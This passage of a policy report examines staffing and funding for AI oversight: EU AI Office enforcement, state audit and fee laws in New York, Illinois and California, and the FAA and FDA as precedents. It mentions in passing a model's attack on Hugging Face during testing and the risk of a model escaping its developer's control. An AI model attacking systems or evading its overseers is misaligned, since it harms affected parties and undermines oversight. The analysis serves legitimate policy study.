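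Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the requests an investigation, which is probably too strong, because in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. The article also reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, whereas the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. A Commission official replied that the Office would not apply the rules to the testing phase, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Office has no general right to test a model before release, which UK AISI often does with developers' consent.

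### Whether staff shortages explain the lack of fines

Four months would be a very short time for the Commission to investigate and fine a large company, however many staff it had. The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, even though Christoph describes the Act's enforcement team as larger and more experienced than the AI Office's.

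The Office also lacked final procedural rules for its investigations and fines, which were still a draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026). The draft gives the Commission five years to impose a fine and restarts that period whenever the Commission takes one of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years. These rules would help an office with few investigators, because slow cases would not easily expire, but they would also reduce the pressure to decide cases soon.

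The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers only if these fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The models involved in this year's incidents are newer, so that deadline does not apply to them.

American pressure may have made the Commission more cautious, but President Trump's opposition alone probably does not explain why it has not fined an AI developer. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, and Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission already knew that he objected to such penalties when it imposed the fine.

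The absence of fines so far can therefore be explained without a staff shortage. A shortage probably slows the analysis of the safety answers, and it will matter more if the Office has to prove that a developer's tests were inadequate. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding obligations rely on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked for the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about evaluation results and computing use. If the Office has still not evaluated a frontier model once its procedural rules are final and the 2027 recruits are at work, a lack of testers will be a much more convincing explanation.

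Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that pressed for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wants the Office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That would also be the best use of its roughly 40 safety staff.

### New duties from the Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also expanded the Office's role to include supervising AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

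In November 2025 the AI Office planned to hire 53 more staff to centralize enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The Office has grown by about 20 since it reported a total of 125 staff, and another 40 posts are due in 2027. Together these additions would slightly exceed the planned 53, but the new staff would also have to supervise frontier models, where Pour Demain already saw a shortage.

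Since December 2, the Office and national authorities have shared enforcement of a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about such apps on the first day, but did so under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It had also used that law in January to open an investigation into X over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). When a platform is involved, the Commission can therefore use a second law and the larger team that enforces it.

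The new ban also adds to the demands on the Office's attention. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, and many were not ready on time. Governments had to name their authorities and a single contact point by August 2, 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that seven months after that deadline, the Commission's list of contact points included only eight of the 27 countries. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Blavatnik School of Government) describes how most countries are dividing the work among several existing regulators. This will make it hard to count how many people work on AI, even when every authority is in place. *The EU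 AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that the delays were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

The Commission alone supervises frontier models, so these gaps do not directly weaken that supervision. They matter for products that smaller companies build on someone else's model, including many of the apps that the December ban targets. In a country whose AI authority is not yet working, a victim of such an app can still go to court, but has to pay to bring the case. Enforcement of Europe's privacy law has had a similar problem since 2018, because some national authorities have too few staff and apply the law inconsistently.

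## State offices, developer fees and private auditors

A government that cannot hire enough testers can make developers pay for oversight. It can charge them a fee to fund its own staff, as New York has chosen to do, or require them to hire private auditors, as Illinois has. California has written rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one.

Developers can easily afford either fees or private audits. Under the assumptions in the earlier testing example, a full test of one model costs about $520,000, or about four minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The harder problems are ensuring that testers who depend on the industry's money still report what they find, and that someone in government can tell good work from bad.

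### New York's fee-funded office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the changes brought the law closer to California's but also gave a new office the power to write rules. The office reports to the head of the Department of Financial Services, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

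Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay "pro rata assessments", or shares of its costs, to fund it, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. The department already charges banks and insurers for supervising them, so it has the staff and procedures to collect such a fee.

The office's staff size is still unclear. Twenty staff at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or $800,000 per company if five developers split the bill equally. Fifty staff would cost $10 million, as much as the US center's whole appropriation, or $2 million per company. New York could therefore match the federal testing budget without spending general tax revenue.

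The office may not need that many people. It will write rules, publish annual reports from 2028 and handle incident reports, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says can come from the public as well as developers. That work takes lawyers and a few engineers who notice when a report leaves something out, and the fee does not make those engineers easier to recruit.

A fee has a big advantage over a private audit contract because a developer that dislikes the office's questions still has to pay and cannot take its money to a friendlier office. Industry fees also pay for much of US drug review, where companies negotiate over what the regulator promises in return.

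### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with earlier state laws, which rely on documents that developers write themselves.

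Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California analysis that also covers the Illinois law, lists what an audit must contain. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the work and must report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and any material deviations
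- how well the developer's internal controls work, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them
- how the auditor did the work, who took part and what conflicts of interest they had

The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary from the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

An audit of this kind checks whether a company follows the law and its own published safety framework. It can confirm that a developer ran the hacking tests it promised, but it does not have to assess whether those tests were hard enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The audit therefore cannot replace the work of UK AISI or the US center, though it could catch a company that skips its own safety steps under pressure to launch.

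The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but AI auditors have hardly any. In a letter about a related California bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". These groups have an interest in delaying audits, but their criticism has some basis, since even METR lacks the capacity to measure every new model.

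The state's own role is small. Developers must send the emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also report serious incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. The agency has experience with technical oversight through its nuclear safety division, but reading an AI audit takes different expertise, and officials who cannot judge how thorough an audit is have to trust the auditor.

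### California's rules for auditors

An early version of California's 2025 frontier AI law would have required large developers to hire an auditor each year and send the results to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that deal with the auditors instead.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to use them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these organizations to accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle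 the case.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes earlier plans for a state commission that could charge the private verifiers fees to cover its costs. One draft would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. The final law has none of these provisions and appropriates no money, so the agency has to fit the new work into its existing budget unless the legislature adds to it.

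Fathom, the nonprofit behind the bill, argued that private verifiers could adapt faster than a regulator, and pointed to the private board that sets American accounting standards. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the framework lacked "clear incentives". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes both. TechNet's objection also applies to the signed law, because a developer that already publishes its own safety reports gains little from paying for a voluntary assessment, except perhaps a better position in court or with cautious customers.

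The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law must register first. The auditors pay an annual fee, which cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the system.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an August 2025 estimate by the Government Operations Agency that registering auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That includes building the website, staff, complaints and enforcement. If fees had to cover all of it and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could drive away small nonprofits. With 500 auditors, each would owe $10,000 to $20,000. The estimate is for an older version of the bill, and the state could pay part of the cost from general revenue. Even so, California may spend about as much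 on registering auditors as the US center spends on testing models.

The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets rules on auditors' independence. Auditors may not assess systems they helped to build, and anyone who worked on the subject of an audit at the developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors may not discuss a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from working for the developer for a year afterwards, but the final law dropped that rule, so an auditor can join the developer as soon as the report is done. Developers can offer several times an auditor's salary, so the prospect of a job may influence an auditor more than the audit fee does.

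Applicants to the registry describe their methods and qualifications. The state publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the applicants, and it does not certify their quality. The auditor has to disclose any gaps in the access it received, but it gives the report to the company, not the state.

| Law | Public office | Who pays | Are outside audits compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
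| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Large developers, through assessments | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Developers pay their auditors | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Companies may pay the verifiers; no fee for the state | No |
| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | Auditors, through registration fees | Only where another law requires one |

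The draft Great American AI Act would go further than Illinois and require large developers to be audited twice a year by an auditor licensed by the US center. Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

### Voluntary auditors and embedded evaluators

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, addresses some of the same issues but is not a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it. The Illinois attorney general will be able to read the audit and act on it, while a company that receives a bad report under the accord faces embarrassment at most, and only if the report becomes public.

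Two developers have promised to give outsiders more permanent access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organizations who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could see things that a review just before launch misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face. They could ask about such an incident the same day and follow how a model changes during training. But working alongside the developer's staff for months may make evaluators more sympathetic to them. The developer can also still send embedded evaluators away, as it can any outside evaluator.

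A law that Anthropic proposed in June would remove some of that discretion. It would give evaluators a right to the unredacted risk report, the most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators would publish their own review of the report, and the developer could restrict what they wrote only to keep details confidential. METR had weaker terms when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions.

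### Who pays the outside evaluators

The best-known outside evaluators are small. METR had a few dozen staff in 2025 and relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. The grant was meant to last several years, so METR's yearly spending was probably of the same order as the US center's. When it launched in January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on auditing standards, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years.

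Some private auditors are commercial firms. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for hacking ability, works for leading developers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. A commercial firm can grow faster than a charity and pay salaries closer to the developers' own, but it needs repeat business from a handful of customers, and losing one could cost it a large part of its income.

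Donations don't completely remove an auditor's conflicts of interest. METR relies on the companies it tests for free access to their models, and some of the largest donors to AI safety work were early investors in Anthropic. These ties are weaker than a contract for a particular audit, and there is no public evidence that they have changed any result.

It would be better if the developer paying for an audit did not choose the auditor. In its proposal, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common fund, so that they do not depend on any one developer. A state could raise the money with a charge like New York's and then assign auditors to developers itself, but none of the three states does this.

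### How delegation reduces the need for staff

Delegation means letting the company, or an auditor it pays, do checks that government staff would otherwise do. In the earlier examples, this reduced the staff needed for 20 models a year from about 52 testers to nine checkers. If the checkers also repeated the full test on two models chosen at random, the office would need about 13 people.

Repeat tests would almost certainly catch, within a year, an evaluator who cut corners on every model, because any retest could expose the problem. One bad evaluation among 20 good ones would have only a 10% chance of being retested. An office that never repeats a test needs four fewer staff but has to judge the work from reports alone.

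Delegating to private auditors has advantages besides a smaller government payroll. Private firms can hire in weeks, while the EU AI Office takes months, and the firms are not bound by civil service salaries. They can also specialize, since a government office may need a virologist for only a few weeks a year, but a firm that serves several developers can keep one busy. When many models need auditing at once, officials can bring in several firms instead of permanently employing enough people for the busiest month.

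The main argument against private auditing is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports a serious flaw may lose the contract, and the developer can look for one that finds less. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch to another agency, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. California bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, which prevents the crudest form of this pressure, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

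Over time, officials who only read other people's reports also lose the ability to do the tests, and eventually to see what is wrong with them. Nine capable checkers are harder to recruit than nine ordinary testers because checkers need more experience than the people they check. Aviation has tried delegation for longer than almost any other industry, and Amodei has named the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulating AI.

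### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades because a new airliner requires far more checks than its own staff could do. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the delegated work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

In 2009 Boeing set up a unit under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing employees in the unit checked designs against federal rules and could approve many of them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid these employees and, under the new program, also selected them. Previously, the FAA had appointed such engineers itself. In October 2019 a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions reported that the unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45, or one official for every 33 Boeing employees.

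The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. The software acted on the reading of a single sensor, although the plane had two. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could initially move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

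The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the session, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

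The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2015 that the FAA lacked a sound way to decide how many people it needed to oversee company units that do certification work on its behalf. In February 2021 the inspector general reported that FAA engineers had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software, until after the first crash. Boeing had presented the software as a modification of an existing system, so it got little attention. By the end, the FAA had delegated about nine-tenths of the plane's certification plans. Its engineers were also still struggling to balance their own certification work with oversight of Boeing's unit.

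The effects of the FAA's staff shortage are hard to separate from those of the information it was missing. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a bigger office could have been deceived too. But an engineer with time to follow the design through 2016 would have been more likely to ask why the software had become four times as powerful.

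Congress changed the system in December 2020 without ending delegation. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it at makers of large aircraft, and assigns its own staff to advise them.
- Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and face penalties for interfering with the employees' work.
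- The FAA has to review critical design features itself before it can delegate them, including assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Congress authorized more money for engineers and for specialists in software and human behavior.

An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had made retaliation harder, though managers could still influence some members' pay and furlough ranking. The FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in September 2025, in alternating weeks with the agency's inspectors.

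### Where the comparison holds

The closest parallel is that an AI auditor cannot examine a model or an incident that the developer does not mention, just as the FAA could not examine a change it did not know about. The 2016 change to MCAS also shows the risk in lighter reviews of small updates, such as METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because they depend on the developer to describe the changes fully.

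The ratio of checkers to those they check is also similar. If Illinois had two officials reading audits of five developers, they could spend plenty of time on each audit. But if neither had ever tested a model, they would be in a worse position than the FAA's 45, most of whom at least knew how aircraft work.

The members of Boeing's unit depended on Boeing for their careers. The state laws avoid that problem by using outside auditors. A METR researcher, for example, does not need a promotion from OpenAI. But a developer can replace an outside firm more easily than Boeing could dismiss 1,500 engineers, and the firm may have no other customer as large.

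The bigger difference is that the FAA had power to delegate. No one may sell an airliner without its approval, so its delegates' findings had legal force and the agency could take the work back, as it did after the crashes. AI models need no such government approval. Illinois and California cannot stop a release because of an audit's findings, and neither can the White House under the accord.

Aircraft certification also has detailed standards. Engineers generally have to show that a failure that could destroy an airliner will occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and they have decades of accident data to support the calculation. No AI auditor can make a comparable estimate of the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. AI models also change faster than aircraft. A leading model may have a successor within weeks, while later versions of the 737 still share much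 of the design of the first, which flew in 1967.

After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers faster than regulators can ground an aircraft, but it cannot recall an open-weight model.

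## Drug review in the United States: user fees and deadlines

No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992 Congress gave the agency more money for these reviews and less time to finish them, and researchers have since tracked hundreds of the drugs it approved. This makes the FDA the best-measured case of a regulator whose resources and deadlines changed by law. But because both changed at once, simply comparing the years before and after 1992 cannot separate their effects.

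### The 1992 bargain

Around 1990, companies often waited two years or more for a decision on a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) had companies pay fees to the FDA, which used the money to hire reviewers and promised to finish most reviews by a set deadline. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* lists the fee for one application as $100,000 in 1993 and $233,000 in 1996. By fiscal 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million.

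The FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications, which are for drugs that could greatly improve treatment, within six. For most new drugs, the review period now starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the full wait is about twelve months for standard applications and eight for priority ones.

If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law requires the FDA to meet these dates. The agency is under pressure to meet them because the user-fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates new targets and fees with the industry, and if Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would lose the money for thousands of salaries.

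| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on drug review | about 1,300 in 1992 | about 2,300 in 2001; 5,153 in fiscal 2025 |
| Share of review costs paid by fees | none | about half in 2008 |
| Average review time | 33 months in 1991 | 19 months in 2001 |

The earlier staff figures come from a 2002 report by what is now the Government Accountability Office. The fee share and review times come from KFF Health News. The latest staff figure, in full-time equivalents, comes from the FDA, which says it spent $1.36 billion in fees on drug review that year.

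Faster work accounts for only part of the time saved. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that the average number of priority approvals more than doubled after 1992. Priority reviews have a six-month target, so as more drugs qualify for them, the average review time falls even if each type of review takes as long as before.

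### More staff or a different source of money

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tested whether it mattered that the new money came from industry. They examined how review times for 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 varied with the size of the FDA's staff and the characteristics of the company. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff appeared to matter much more than its source.

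The study's main strength is that it covers a long period, including years when the FDA's staff was growing but there were no fees or deadlines yet. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, said the effect of staffing was visible several years before the law passed, and that tests for other effects of the law were "unrevealing", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). If the staff had stayed at its 1980 level, the average approval would still have taken about 24 months. On this evidence, Congress could have shortened reviews as much with ordinary tax money.

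The estimate holds only over a limited range. At that rate, 1,000 extra staff would cut 33 months from a review, which was the entire average review time in 1991. Each additional reviewer must eventually save less time than the one before.

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, gave the law itself more credit for shortening approval times than Carpenter's team did. They also found no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Berndt's team compared approval times before and under the law, so their estimate includes the effect of the reviewers whom the fees paid for. Carpenter's team looked for any effect beyond those reviewers, which helps reconcile the two findings.

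Neither result settles whether industry money makes the FDA more lenient, a question that New York's planned charge on AI developers also raises. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the money probably affects approvals. But Wolfe (2014) also attributed the influence to changes in laws, regulations and attitudes that came with the fees, so the effect of the money alone is very hard to measure.

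### What happens just before a deadline

More staff and a tighter deadline both shorten a review, but only more staff does so without reducing the work. If a review takes 60 person-months, three people need 20 months and six people need ten. Three people with a ten-month deadline have only 30 person-months, so they must skip half the work, take time from other drugs or work much longer hours.

Deadlines also cause decisions to bunch in the last weeks before the target date. Reviewers can approve a clear case early, but they tend to keep working on a difficult one until the date is close, when they must approve the drug, turn it down for the time being or miss the target. Extra staff alone would not cause this bunching, because they speed up reviews without making any particular date important.

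*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. In the original results, the odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved just before a deadline, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The ranges are wide because few drugs have either problem.

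Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the journal a few months later. They pointed out errors in the data and said the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and still found a link, but it was weaker, so the original ratios are too high to rely on.

In a 2012 paper in the American Journal of Political Science, Carpenter and other co-authors again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Evidence from the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that deadlines can lead to these problems by cutting short the discussion at the end of a review. A recent survey of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, still describes the link between deadlines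 and the quality of decisions as only potential.

The main doubt is whether the deadline causes the problems or difficult drugs are simply more likely to be approved near it. A drug with ambiguous data takes longer to review and is also more likely to turn out harmful. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after their deadlines, which took even longer to review. If difficulty explained everything, those drugs should have had at least as many problems. The deadline probably has some effect of its own, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

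The FDA can already add three months to a review when a company submits substantial new information late. The next fee agreement, for fiscal 2028 to 2032, would give the agency another way to avoid having to decide by the original deadline. Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* describes a one-time extension, at the agency's discretion, for companies responding to problems found in a factory inspection. Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* says the agency and the industry negotiated for more than a year. It also says the FDA has to send its proposal to Congress by January 15 and that the current law expires on September 30, 2027.

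### Earlier access and later harm

Faster reviews bring useful drugs to patients sooner, even if they also let through more harmful ones. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* observed that critics accused the FDA of being both too fast and too slow, with little evidence for either charge. Researchers tried to provide that evidence in two 2008 studies.

The economist Mary Olson found in *The Risk We Bear* that new drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious reactions, including ones that led to hospitalization or death. Her study considers only the speed of a review, so it does not distinguish a well-staffed review from a rushed one. Doctors and patients also report only some reactions, and they may report more for a drug that is in the news.

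In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated the gains from earlier access to drugs under the fee law at $14 billion to $31 billion, shared between patients and drug companies. At $100,000 for each year of life, that equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that drugs companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 life-years. The lowest estimate of the gain was therefore two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss.

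That upper limit overstates the law's harm in one respect, since some of the withdrawn drugs would have reached patients under the old system too. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, which are far more common than withdrawn drugs. The estimate of the gains also depends on what buyers were willing to pay, and people can overestimate a new drug's value. The calculation is good evidence that faster review was worthwhile overall, but it doesn't show that the deadlines were worthwhile, because much of the speed came from the added staff.

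A later Health Affairs study, co-authored by Wolfe, estimated that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law received a black-box warning or left the market within 16 years, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The increase may partly reflect regulators becoming more willing to issue warnings, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison among drugs approved under the same rules.

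### The 2025 staff cuts

In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 positions and laid off more than one in six employees, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical review. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent agency, had said the cuts would spare drug reviewers. The division that handles safety questions from doctors and patients lost between 75% and 90% of its staff. Many other employees, including senior scientists, retired or resigned.

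The FDA still met nearly all its review deadlines in 2025, according to the FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, which summarizes an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 novel drugs approved that year. Silverman and Pham's *It's About Time* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. By its own count, the agency met all ten of its review goals in fiscal 2024 and eight of ten in fiscal 2025.

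The FDA showed signs of strain in the third quarter of 2025. It missed 11% of its decision dates, up from an average of 4%, according to an analysis by the investment bank RBC reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. The share of drugs approved fell from about 87% to 73%. The FDA makes only a few dozen of these decisions each quarter, so a handful of difficult applications could account for much of the change. There is also no sign in the FDA's preliminary figures that reviewers were turning drugs away to save time. The first-round approval rate for priority drugs barely changed, from 77% of those filed in fiscal 2023 to 76% of those filed the following year, while the rate for standard drugs rose from 56% to 68%.

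By Carpenter's 2003 estimate, losing 3,500 people would add almost ten years to a review. This did not happen, partly because most of those who left were not reviewers. The FDA also now has deadlines, which managers can meet by moving people from other work. A staff shortage is therefore more likely to affect meetings with companies, factory inspections and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that drug developers are having a harder time dealing with the agency. Any harm from weaker reviews would take years to appear.

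The cuts also affected the FDA's performance reporting. Partly because of staff departures, the agency could give official results for its animal drug program only up to September 7, 2025, about three weeks before the fiscal year ended.

The FDA has been slow to rebuild its staff. In the summer of 2026 it wanted to hire about 2,200 people and had about 600 in the process of joining, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. By the end of September, its center for drugs had gained a net ten employees, and its center for biologics, which covers vaccines and gene therapies, had lost 36. At least ten people held the top posts at these two centers between the start of 2025 and May 2026. The agency also has no permanent commissioner. Gardner (2026) reported on December 1, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that some analysts expect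 none before President Trump's term ends.

The FDA was still meeting most of its decision deadlines in the autumn. In November it missed the one for Savara's drug for a rare lung disease, after 11 months of review and one extension, and gave no reason. Analysts suspected "bandwidth issues" but also called missed dates rare, according to BioSpace's *FDA will miss rare decision deadline for Savara candidate after three-month delay*.

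### Reviews in one to two months

Two months after the layoffs, the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, under which it promised selected companies a much faster decision, in one to two months. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said companies could submit most of an application before their clinical trial ended, so reviewers would do some of their work before the official clock started.

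Cutting a ten-month review to two months without reducing the work takes five times as many people at once. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School made a similar point in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*. He said that FDA reviewers usually analyze a company's data from scratch, and that it was unclear where the resources to do this in two months would come from, or "what kind of corners it will be cutting". RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Supporters said the faster timeline would help patients with serious illnesses and small companies that can't wait long.

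The first four approvals came within two months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. Two were relatively easy cases, a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy and a form of an antibiotic that the FDA had first approved in 2002. The agency rejected another candidate, so a voucher did not guarantee approval.

Critics objected to the program's procedures as well as its speed. The commissioner's office chose the drugs by criteria that companies found unclear, and a council of political appointees oversaw the reviews. In June 2026 an FDA memo confirmed that a former acting head of the drug center had interfered in the review of a Sanofi diabetes drug, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*. Sanofi had reportedly asked to give up its voucher.

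By November the program had largely stopped, according to a Reuters story cited in BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers but had awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May. The agency said the work was continuing. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* reports that nine drugs remained in the program and could return to standard reviews, which take 10 to 12 months.

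Twelve approvals are too few to show whether the reviews were safe. In the Health Affairs study, about 4% of drugs eventually left the market for safety reasons. At that rate, 12 drugs would average about half a withdrawal. Even if the fast reviews tripled that risk, the chance of seeing no withdrawals would be roughly one in five. The program has shown that the FDA can decide within two months on drugs its leaders select, but not that it could do so for every application with its present staff.

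### Where AI review differs

The FDA can refuse approval, so a shortage of reviewers before 1992 mainly made patients wait longer. The US center and UK AISI have no such power, so a model can go on sale without a proper examination if testers are too few or run out of time in the 30-day AI window.

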